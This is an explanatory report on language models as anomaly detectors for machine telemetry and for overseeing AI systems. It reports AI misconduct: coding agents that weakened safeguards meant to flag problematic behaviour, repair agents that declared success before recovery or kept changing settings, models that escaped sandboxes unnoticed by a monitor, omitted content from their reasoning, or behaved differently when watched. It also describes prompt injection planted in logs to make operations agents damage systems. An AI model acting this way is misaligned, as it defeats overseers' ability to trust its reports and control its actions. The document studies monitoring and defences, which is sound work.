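An engineer would have to check about 28 alarms to find each real one. Catching all ten anomalies would raise precision only to 3.9%, because nearly all the alarms come from normal readings. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could give only nine false alarms a day, or about one per 27,000 normal readings. On TSB-AD's univariate series, where 4.5% of the readings are anomalous, a detector with the original error rates would have a precision of 98%.

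Monitoring software can reduce the work by grouping alarms that are close together into one incident. If the nine correct alarms come from one fault, and the false ones come in runs of about 20 readings, the 255 alarms become 13 incidents. Only one of the 13 is real, so precision is still just 8%, but 13 checks a day is manageable.

Grouping helps much less if the false alarms are scattered at random, because they then fall in about 226 different minutes. Waiting for three alarms in a row on the same channel is an easy way to remove random false alarms, since independent errors would produce such a run by chance about once in 11 years. The rule delays every alarm by two minutes and misses any spike that lasts one reading. It also doesn't remove persistent false alarms, which a test on satellite data shows can occur.

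### ATSADBench

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*, introduced a benchmark called ATSADBench in January. They simulated a satellite's star sensors and gyroscopes and inserted three kinds of fault: a frozen value, a constant offset and an error that changes over time. Each fault appears in three settings, which makes nine tasks:

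- The detector receives one channel.
- It receives many channels, and the faulty sensor helps to steer the satellite, so the fault spreads to other channels.
- It receives many channels, and the faulty sensor is a backup, so nothing else changes.

The paper reports 108,000 data points in total, although nine tasks of 8,000 points each make 72,000. Half of the test data is anomalous.

Liu and colleagues tested two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, because confidential satellite data can't be sent to an outside company. They compared these models with neural networks trained on normal data, including TFMAE and GCAD. The table shows average F1, with a last row for a program that flags everything.

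| Method | One channel | Many channels, steering sensor fails | Many channels, backup sensor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, asked directly | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3, asked directly | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3, forecasting | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3, forecasting | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| TFMAE | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| GCAD | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Flag every reading | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

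On data with many channels, both language models scored lower than a program that flags everything, while GCAD was accurate. On data with one channel, forecasting with a language model beat both trained networks. GCAD scored zero when the single channel froze, a kind of fault that forecasting detectors often miss.

Liu and colleagues found that the language models mistook normal fluctuations in other channels for anomalies. The amount of history may matter too. With one channel, the models received 500 or 1,000 readings at a time, but with many channels they received only 10 or 20, which cover 5 or 10 seconds. Sensor drift is hard to detect in 5 seconds of data. Liu and colleagues chose these lengths because they worked best in preliminary tests, so longer windows may have caused other problems.

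### Measures for an operator

ATSADBench also has three measures meant for the people who receive the alarms. Each applies to whole windows, and a window counts as an alarm if the model flags enough of its readings.

- Alarm accuracy is the share of windows that the detector judges correctly.
- Alarm latency is the number of windows from the start of a fault to the first alarm.
- Alarm contiguity is the longest unbroken run of alarms during a fault, as a share of the fault's length.

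With many channels, the language models' alarm accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.57, about the same as tossing a coin for each window. Contiguity never exceeded 0.09, so the alarms kept starting and stopping while the fault continued. Latency was 1.2 to 2.5 windows, but tossing a coin would also produce a first alarm after about two windows. A detector that raises alarms constantly would get the best possible latency and contiguity, so neither measure is very useful without alarm accuracy.

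Liu and colleagues added four solved examples, one normal sequence and three explained anomalies, to the direct prompt. F1 rose by 11 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 28 for Qwen3, and contiguity rose even more, but alarm accuracy fell slightly, to 0.49 and 0.48. When half the data is anomalous, flagging more readings can produce this pattern, so the examples may have made the models more likely to raise an alarm without making them better at telling faults from normal data.

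They also tried retrieval-augmented generation, which usually means looking up relevant documents and adding them to the prompt. Here, the program looked up the most similar normal window in the training data. The change in F1 ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 16, with no consistent benefit. A window of numbers doesn't explain how a gyroscope fails, so the test is weak evidence about whether manuals or fault reports would help.

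### One real satellite failure

In July 2022, a gyroscope fault spread through a satellite's steering system and damaged its structure. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3 2,000 seconds of the satellite's 45-channel telemetry, with the fault starting halfway through, and used the forecasting method. Qwen3 raised the alarm promptly with all three prompts. The false alarms before the fault differed:

| Prompt | False alarms | Approximate number of readings |
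|---|---|---|
| No examples | 220–257 s and 440–459 s | 110 |
| With a normal example | none | 0 |
| With a retrieved normal window | 240–499 s | 520 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that retrieval made false alarms worse, and it did increase the number of falsely flagged readings by a factor of almost five. When those readings are grouped into separate alarms, however, the retrieval prompt produced one false alarm and the plain prompt produced two. Requiring three flagged readings in a row would have removed none of these alarms, because even the shortest lasted 19 seconds.

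The F1 of 0.94 with an example is impressive, but it was measured on less than 17 minutes of normal operation. A detector that averages one false alarm an hour would raise none in a period that short about three times in four.

### Industrial signals and a very simple forecaster

Baranov, Alnegheimish and colleagues extended SigLLM to several channels in *Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Industrial Signals*, presented at the Prognostics and Health Management Society's 2026 European conference. Their program labels each value with its channel, as in "d0:50, d1:30, d2:100", and Mistral-7B, a model from 2023, forecasts the next values.

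With the extra channels, SigLLM's F1 fell from 0.43 to 0.40 on one of NASA's two collections of spacecraft data and from 0.43 to 0.39 on the other. AER, the neural network that had led Alnegheimish and colleagues' earlier comparison, scored 0.66 and 0.76.

They then used two and a half years of wind turbine data from GE Vernova, recorded every ten minutes. The manufacturer had told them that the turbine behaved abnormally for two months in 2024. They ran each method on four channels and counted the anomaly as found if an alarm overlapped it. The counts in the table follow from the published F1 scores.

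| Forecaster | Channels where it found the anomaly | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 4 of 4 | 7 | 0.53 |
| SigLLM, several channels | 2 of 4 | 7 | 0.31 |
| SigLLM, one channel | 1 of 4 | 10 | 0.13 |
| Chronos-2, pretrained on time series | 1 of 4 | 14 | 0.11 |

The best-scoring method in the study by Baranov and colleagues was a simple rule that uses no model and predicts that nothing will change. One anomaly is too little to establish a ranking, and the order changed when they forecast further ahead, but none of the pretrained models was clearly better than the rule. K-means clustering also showed the abnormal period clearly in one channel, because the readings had moved to a different range. Baranov and colleagues caution that even the methods with better scores would need more validation, threshold tuning and human review before anyone used them for alarms.

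### Delay and cost

SigLLM took hours to process the turbine data, while Chronos-2 took minutes. To reduce the running time, Baranov and colleagues scored only one reading in every 100, so an alarm could come as late as 1,000 minutes (almost 17 hours) after a fault began. Scoring every reading would remove this delay but take about 100 times as long.

Newer models can also be slow. SAGE, the system with four analysers, took about 80 seconds per 400 readings with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Kang and colleagues report about 34 seconds with GPT-5.1. Running SAGE on all the storage cluster's channels would mean processing 616 windows a day, which with Sonnet would take about 17 million tokens and nearly 14 hours. This is feasible, but an alarm that takes more than a minute is too late for a machine that has to shut down within seconds.

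Wang and colleagues estimate that judging the 712,000 test log messages from the BGL supercomputer one at a time would cost $837 to $1,675 with the cheaper language models. At that rate, 0.12 to 0.24 cents per message, checking a system that writes a million lines a day would cost roughly $1,200 to $2,400 a day. Sending messages in batches or running a cheap filter first would reduce the cost.

### Getting the same answer twice

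Unlike a z-score program, a language model often returns different results for the same data. This can happen even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting at which the model always chooses the most probable token, because small rounding differences can change which token is most probable. Those differences depend on what else the server is processing. In the tests on tables, GPT-6 Luna changed 13% of its verdicts when the same request was repeated.

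The other detailed measurements come from models that check software for security problems, a similar task in which most items are harmless. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) cites a scanner whose verdicts changed for 14% of items over five runs at temperature zero. In its own tests, overall F1 was usually stable even for scanners that kept changing their verdicts on individual items, so a benchmark score can't show whether a particular alarm would appear again. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical runs gave the same verdict on 93.1% of 8,115 candidates.

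Correct alarms seem to be more repeatable than doubtful ones. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran several models five times on the same code. Of the problems the models reported, 85% of those that matched a conventional scanner's findings turned up in all five runs, compared with only 14% of the rest. A monitor could therefore query the model several times and raise an alarm only when the answers match. This multiplies the computation, and it won't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. Nobody in these studies tested it on telemetry.

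### Setting a threshold

An engineer who gets 255 alarms a day and has time to check 20 needs a way to make the detector less sensitive. Raising the cut-off does this for a z-score, but a language model that answers only "normal" or "anomalous" has no cut-off to raise, and telling it to be more cautious about flagging anomalies has an unpredictable effect.

SigLLM's forecasting method, SAGE and the decision models provide a score. Any other model can be asked five times and its alarms counted, but this gives only six possible scores, too few to pick out one reading in 27,000.

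An engineer also needs enough normal data to test any threshold. To be 95% confident that a detector makes fewer than one mistake in 27,000 normal readings, the engineer would need about 81,000 normal readings without a false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. The storage cluster produces that many in eight hours. But false alarms tend to come in runs, so a realistic test would take much longer and should include weekends, backups and other routine changes.

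### When normal behaviour changes

Machines wear out, seasons change and operators adjust settings. A detector trained on last year's data may then raise alarms about behaviour that has become normal. Baranov and colleagues call this one of the main problems with trained detectors, since somebody has to decide when to retrain each one.

A language model that receives only recent readings does not rely on training data from the machine, which can go out of date. But it also has no older readings with which to compare a slow change. In the turbine study, GPU memory limited SigLLM to windows of 40 readings, which cover less than seven hours. Two months into a fault, every reading in such a window is abnormal, so the window looks consistent. The method can detect the beginning and end of the fault but may classify everything between them as normal. Describing the machine's normal behaviour in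 the prompt would help, but somebody would have to keep the description up to date.

If a company uses a hosted model and the provider replaces it, the false-alarm rate may also change suddenly, even though the machine has not changed. The company could detect this by running the same set of old recordings through each new version. Neither ATSADBench nor the turbine study measured how accuracy changes over time.

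### Finding the cause

After an alarm, engineers have to find out what failed, which they call root-cause analysis. They use metrics (measurements over time), logs, and traces, which record the path of a single request through a system's many programs. Unlike the models that answered SHAD's questionnaire in one call, an agent can run searches and write code to do this analysis.

The best-known test is *OpenRCA*, with 335 failures from a telecom company, a bank and an online market, and more than 68 GB of telemetry. The agent has to give the requested details, such as the faulty component, the reason and the time. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.3% of the cases. Scores have since risen a great deal. In August 2026, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, compared general coding agents (Codex and Claude Code) with RCA-Agent,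 the program that came with the benchmark:

| Model | General coding agent | RCA-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.9% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.9% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 20.2% | 28.0% |

ITBench-AA is a similar test with 59 incidents on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The agent must list the components that caused each incident. It scores zero if it misses any, and otherwise its score is the share of its list that is correct. When Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) appeared in May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% and cost $5.38 per incident. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* showed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%. Longer investigations did not produce better answers in the May results. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 steps and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46%.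 Models that investigated too much tended to list symptoms as causes.

### What goes wrong in an investigation

In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues ran RCA-Agent on all of OpenRCA with five models, most of them from 2025. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to find and classify errors in the 1,675 runs, and people checked its classifications. A run could contain several errors.

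| Error | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Misinterpreted what the data meant | 71% |
| Skipped a relevant component or measurement | 64% |
| Took a symptom for the cause | 40% |
| Wrote code that failed | 27% |
| Relied on one kind of telemetry | 27% |
| Looked at the wrong time | 23% |
| Did not check the finding against another source | 19% |

Kim and colleagues blame the agent's design more than the models, because all five models made the two most common errors in over half of their runs. But the five models may also have shared some weaknesses. Huang and colleagues' results support the design explanation only partly, since replacing RCA-Agent with a general coding agent helped GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 on OpenRCA but not the other two models. Adding warnings about common errors to the agent's prompt did not help. The agent repeated the warnings in its reasoning and then made the same mistakes.

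Huang and colleagues describe a typical misdiagnosis, in which an agent blamed slow requests in a telecom system on a network-error counter because it showed the largest jump. But that counter is always noisy when the system is busy. The cause was an overloaded processor in one container (an isolated program), where usage had risen by a smaller amount, but from almost nothing. Calculating a z-score for each channel first could have prevented this mistake.

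In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026), an ordinary program picked out the unusual readings and GPT-5.2 interpreted them. GPT-5.2 solved 11 of 78 cases on its first attempt. It solved 28 when given rules about which measurements point to which fault, derived from labelled failures on a sister system. With rules that a model wrote from only the names of the faults and measurements, it solved 15. The rules based on past failures helped much more, but a company needs a record of correctly diagnosed failures to produce them.

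Agents can also name the right cause without having established it, and an engineer can't easily tell such a guess from a proper diagnosis. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded how each fault spread through the system and tested 11 models. The models named at least one correct component in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a real path in only 61.5%. They found the exact set of causes in 20.7%. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that in about 30% of cases GPT-5 gave the right answer without collecting enough evidence to confirm it.

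### When there is nothing to find

Almost all of these tests start from a real failure, but in the cluster example, 96% of the alarms are false. An agent that always finds a cause would do more harm than good there. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 benchmarks and marks only one, ORCA-bench, as fully covering cases where nothing is wrong. According to the paper, the weakest model on ORCA-bench invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports.

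False alarms also add to the agent's running time and cost. Kim and colleagues' runs averaged 22 minutes and $0.83 each. At that rate, investigating all 255 daily alarms would take 93 hours of running time and cost about $212, while the 13 grouped incidents would take less than five hours and cost about $11.

Fu and colleagues' own test also has agents repair a running system. A repair counts only if the system recovers under continuing traffic, the fix survives a restart or a repeat of the fault, and the agent changes nothing it shouldn't. Over 3,000 attempts at 20 tasks, the best configuration succeeded 64.3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%, averaged over all reasoning settings.

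In 1,638 attempts the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, but 672 of them still failed. About half of these failures happened because the agent declared success before the system had recovered. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent kept changing settings after it had fixed the fault. Having people approve each change would prevent some of this damage, but they would also need to know when the changes should stop.

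### Instructions hidden in telemetry

Some of the text in a log comes from outsiders. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that visitors to a system choose file names, request details and the name their browser reports, all of which the system records. A language model that later reads the log may treat this text as an instruction, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. A z-score program can't be misled this way, although false numbers can still mislead it.

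The danger grows when the agent can also change the system. According to the survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), researchers have used misleading telemetry to make operations agents damage the systems they managed. In that study, a filter that cleans the telemetry according to its known structure blocked the attacks without harming normal performance. An attacker who knows how the filter works might still find a way around it.

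*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes a check that measures how far metrics, traces and logs disagree. If a log reports an overloaded disk while the disk's own measurements are normal, the agent should not act on the log alone. Agreement doesn't prove that the evidence is true, because several sources may be wrong together. The check could also delay the response to a real fault that appears only in the logs. Limiting what the agent may do can help even when an attack goes unrecognised. If the agent can read telemetry but needs a person's approval to change anything, it may still be misled, but it can't do the damage by itself.

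## Watching other AI systems

AI systems also produce telemetry, both during training and in use. Some of it resembles data from other machines, and some is prose, which should suit a language model better than temperature readings do. The table lists the main things a developer could monitor and, for each, the weaknesses language models showed in tests on machine data that are likely to matter.

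| What the system produces | Form | Weaknesses that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves, such as the prediction error at each step | Numbers | Misread digits, missed slow changes |
| Use of memory, processors and network | Numbers in many channels | The same, and too much text |
| Records of an agent's tool calls (its searches, commands and file changes) | Log-like | Long inputs, changing formats, planted instructions |
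| Written reasoning | Prose | Long inputs, unsupported explanations |
| Activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token | Numbers, often thousands per token | Far too many to write out as text |

### Training runs

While a language model trains, a program records its loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the latest batch of text. For a batch of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(w_k | w_1, …, w_{k−1})

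The loss normally falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A spike can mean corrupted data, a hardware fault or a setting that makes the model change too much at each step.

A simple rule is enough to catch a spike in training loss. For the successive losses 2.31, 2.30, 2.32, 2.29, 2.30, 2.31 and 3.10, the median is 2.31 and the MAD is 0.01, so the last loss has a median-based score of 53, far above the usual cut-off of 3.5. The rule takes very little compute and can run at every step. But it misses a run that has stopped improving, because each loss looks like the ones before it. It can also miss trouble in reinforcement learning, where the model earns a reward for answers that pass a test. If the model finds a loophole in the test, the reward rises as it would in a healthy run, and somebody has to read the answers to notice the problem.

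Language-model agents now monitor some AI training runs for problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) examined how coding agents were speeding up the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

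The category probably comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of tasks involved in AI research, which OpenAI had used earlier in the year to classify its agents' work. There, "monitoring runs" means watching training and evaluation runs, catching problems as they emerge, and getting the runs working properly again. This is broader than detecting anomalies. For example, an agent might notice that a run has crashed, find the faulty machine, and restart the run without it.

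OpenAI described how it judged success in an instalment published in September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). It used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that grades the work of other agents, to determine whether each task had succeeded. It counted only tasks whose true outcome it could establish. OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so the details may have changed.

That procedure works well when an agent has to fix a crashed run, because the run either recovers or doesn't. It works less well for missed problems, because if an agent overlooks a fault and nobody else notices it, the record looks just like that of an uneventful night. Uneventful nights also make the job look easier. If nothing went wrong in 70% of the monitoring tasks and the agent got all of those right, an overall success rate of 79% would mean that it handled only 30% of the real problems (0.70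 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.79). The true share of uneventful tasks could be much lower, but we can't work it out from the success rate alone.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed during the year, so the rise in OpenAI's overall success rates could reflect better delegation as well as better models.

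The 79% therefore can't be compared with the recall of a loss-spike rule. A fair comparison would replay recorded training runs with known faults, such as a corrupted batch or a failing processor, along with long stretches without faults. It would count missed faults and false alarms per day for the rule, the agent, and the two together. The agent would probably help most after an alarm, in finding the cause. But if it checks only the runs that the rule flags, it will miss any run that stalls without triggering the rule.

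An agent that can repair a training run could also weaken the alarms that monitor it, a risk that a fixed rule doesn't bring. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said in an October incident report that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent with permission to restart training shouldn't be able to edit the alarm settings.

### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

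When an agent fails at a long task, its developers want to know where the failure began. Consider an agent that has to report a weather station's total rainfall for March:

1. It finds the station's rainfall files.
2. It opens the file for February.
3. It adds up the 28 daily values correctly.
4. It reports the sum as the total for March.

Researchers usually define the decisive error in a failed run as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This error can come before the wrong answer appears, for example at step 2 when the wrong answer appears at step 4. To find it, a monitor has to infer what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which is harder than spotting a strange message.

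Counting events works well on the public log collections, but it doesn't help here because a run that opens the wrong file has the same number of searches, file reads and calculations as one that opens the right file. The error shows only in the meaning of one file name, so a detector has to compare that name with the task.

Two benchmarks from 2025 showed that the models of the time struggled to locate errors in records of AI agents' work. For Who&When, Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. TRAIL, from the company Patronus AI, has 148 records of agents answering research questions and repairing software, most of which contain several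 errors. Models had to identify the location and type of each error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

*AgenTracer* (2025) inserted faults into successful runs, which gives the exact position of each error without human labelling, and used the results to train a model with 8 billion parameters to locate errors. The model beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When. This gap resembles the one between fine-tuned and prompted models on logs.

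These scores come from models that are now well over a year old. On OpenRCA, the best result roughly quadrupled between the original study and August 2026. Progress on agent records may have been just as fast, so the 2025 scores are poor evidence of how well a monitor built today would perform.

Developers can often rerun an agent's task, which gives agent records an advantage over machine logs. If a monitor flags step 2 as an error, a program can restart the agent from that step several times, with and without a correction, and compare the success rates. If the agent succeeds in 17 of 20 corrected runs and 3 of 20 uncorrected ones, the rates differ by 0.70 and the monitor was almost certainly right that the step mattered. To show that it was the decisive error, the program would also have to check the earlier steps. Reruns cost money, and they are impossible if the agent has already sent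 an email or changed a database that nobody can restore.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor that reads this reasoning avoids the difficulty of reading digits and can sometimes detect a mistake before it happens. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how reliable this kind of monitoring is. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. By this definition, a monitor should catch ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorised actions.

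Developers now typically have one leading AI agent review the actions and reasoning of another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had warned of such a decline in May, drawing partly on interviews with 25 experts.

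One of those properties is that hard problems require written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes how AISI measured this. Researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working, then estimated how long a strong competition student would need for the hardest problems the models could solve. The estimate was about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, compared with at most about 6 minutes for any model tested earlier.

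AISI also explicitly instructed models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had trouble doing so when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the test doesn't show how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

Both results mean that a monitor reading a model's reasoning sees only what the model wrote. Rounding also hides details in a serialized time series, but an engineer can go back to the original measurements. A monitor has no fuller version of the written reasoning to consult, only indirect evidence such as the model's actions and activations.

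Reasoning text is therefore better evidence that a problem exists than that none does. Suppose that one run in 100 involves a problem, and that the reasoning mentions the problem in 80% of those runs and never mentions one falsely. When the reasoning mentions no problem, the chance that the run has one is about 0.2%. If the reasoning mentions only 40% of problems, that chance is about 0.6%, three times as high, even though the text looks the same to the monitor and there are still no false alarms.

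Misleading reasoning matters more when the monitor has little else to go on. An agent that deletes the wrong database leaves evidence in its tool calls, but one that picks the worse of two reasonable options for a bad reason may leave none. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring is liable to fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

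Actions alone are also becoming less informative. AISI told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can do, while a monitor reviewed their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of the runs. The 45% excludes those refusals, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that needed the most complicated actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

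### Outlier scores on activations

Activations are the obvious place to look for what a model didn't write, but writing them out as text for a language model to read is impractical. If each token has 4,096 numbers in one layer, and each number takes four tokens to write, one token's activations at that layer would take up over 16,000 tokens.

A classical outlier score can use the numbers directly. With the Mahalanobis distance, the method works like this:

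1. Run the model on many inputs that people consider normal, and save the activations h from one layer, usually for the last token or as an average over all tokens.
2. Calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
3. Use them to calculate the distance d(h) of each new input.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance is larger than nearly all the distances for normal inputs.

The method doesn't require anyone to describe bad inputs in advance, which makes it appealing for catching problems that have never occurred before. But it needs a lot of data. With 4,096 numbers per token, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and step 3 requires inverting Σ, which is impossible with fewer than 4,097 examples. Researchers therefore often compress the activations first or add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ.

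Having so many dimensions also hides changes that affect only a few of them. For bell-curve data with 4,096 dimensions, normal inputs lie at a distance of about 64 from the mean, give or take 0.7. If an input is ordinary in every dimension except one, where it is 10 standard deviations from the mean, its distance is about √(4,096 + 100), or 64.8. This is only about one standard deviation above the typical distance, so a deviation that would be obvious in that one dimension barely changes the total.

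Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, dealt with a related weakness. Their aim was to recognise inputs that differ only slightly from the training data. Much of the distance comes from variation that all inputs share and that reveals nothing about whether one of them belongs. They therefore fit a second, background distribution to all the data without regard to category, and subtract:

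relative score = d(h)² − d_background(h)²

This raised AUROC by up to 15 points on a test with genetic sequences.

Results for monitoring language models are mixed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used models trained to answer correctly in some contexts and make systematic errors in others. They fitted detectors to activations from the trusted contexts, using many kinds of features and scores. Some detectors separated the two behaviours very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They concluded that such methods may suit low-stakes uses but need to improve before high-stakes use.

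One problem is that unusual behaviour isn't always bad. A polite question in a language missing from the normal examples may produce far more unusual activations than a false answer to a familiar question. If the normal examples contain the bad behaviour, the detector will treat it as normal, just as a large outlier escapes detection by z-score because it inflates the standard deviation.

An odd activation may also reflect only an odd input. Hermary and colleagues found that untrained, random networks did about as well on sensor readings as trained ones. Researchers who claim that an outlier score reveals something about a model's internal state should run the same score on a randomly initialised copy, because if the copy does as well, the score is measuring the input.

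A probe avoids the problem of too many dimensions by measuring activations along one direction. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum w·h + b, trained on activations from examples that people have labelled. If the deviation of 10 standard deviations lies along w, the probe's output will reflect all of it. However, a probe must be trained on examples of the behaviour it should detect, so it may miss new kinds of behaviour.

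OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that uses activation probes as a first filter. The layers above the probes are a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks and also audits current traffic. The audits matter because recorded incidents are mostly problems that somebody has already found.

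### How far results on machines carry over

Language models are bad at reading sensor data, but they may still be able to oversee AI systems. Many of their failures on time series came from splitting numbers into tokens, counting positions or judging 171 channels from small plots. None of these problems arise with a transcript. Its steps are usually numbered, so the monitor can cite "step 2" without counting, and its words have the same meanings as in the model's training text. The results on logs support this, since GPT-5.4 missed almost no anomalies in BGL when it had labelled examples.

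Language models' success at finding anomalies in logs doesn't settle whether they can monitor AI agents. A failing disk can write the same message thousands of times, so a few examples help a lot in recognizing the failure. An agent that misreads its instructions may do it differently each time, and each message may look normal on its own. Engineers can also break a disk on purpose to see what the failure looks like, but when an agent does original research, there may be nobody who knows the right answer, let alone the step where the agent went wrong.

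AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are being monitored, so a detector's error rate in use may differ from its rate in testing. A gyroscope, by contrast, gives the same readings whether or not a detector is running.

In both kinds of monitoring, even a monitor with few errors may produce mostly false alarms, as it would on the storage cluster, because serious problems should be rare in a well-behaved AI system. The amount of material to check is also growing quickly. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. If checking took as long as the work itself, the company would need almost six people to check each researcher's agents. Automated monitors are therefore hard to avoid, and they have to find one bad decision in a very long record. On AnomalyXL's long time series,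 models did much better when they could examine the data with code. Searching a transcript with tools might help a monitor in the same way, but it would find only what the monitor searched for.

Unsupported explanations may do more harm in AI oversight than in machine maintenance. Suppose a monitor reports that an agent "deleted the log at step 12 to hide its mistake". A program can confirm the deletion from the record, but not the motive, because the agent may have been clearing disk space and its own account may not reflect its real reason. A technician can check a diagnosis by opening the pump, but there may be no equivalent way to check a motive. A monitor should therefore report the action and the evidence separately from its guess about the reason, so that a person can act on the deletion even if the guess is wrong.

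### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

A language model and the model that monitors it may make the same mistakes, because they learned from much of the same text and often went through similar training. A thermometer and the program that checks it, by contrast, fail for unrelated reasons. In the rainfall example, suppose the February file is named "rain_03" because it is the third file in the folder. If the model doing the analysis takes 03 to mean March, a monitor that makes the same mistake will approve the run.

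Shared errors can make a monitor look better in tests than it is in use. Suppose a monitor misses 20% of the errors artificially inserted in a test. If an agent then makes 100 errors in use, we would expect the monitor to miss about 20. But if 30 of those errors come from a false belief that the monitor shares, it may miss all 30, plus 20% of the other 70, for a total of 44. Tests should therefore use mistakes that the monitored model made by itself.

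There is good evidence that language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Switching to another company's model may reduce the overlap but probably won't remove it.

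The same concern applies to some figures that companies publish about their agents. OpenAI's September success rates came from an AI classifier, and Anthropic's index of how much research its Claude models lead relies partly on ratings by Claude, according to The Rundown AI. If the grader and the agent make the same mistake about what a task requires, the grader will count a failure as a success. Having people check a random sample, including tasks that the grader passed, would show how often this happens.

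Ordinary programs have different blind spots from language models. For example, a one-line check that a March file has 31 daily values would have stopped the agent at step 2, regardless of how either model interpreted the file name.
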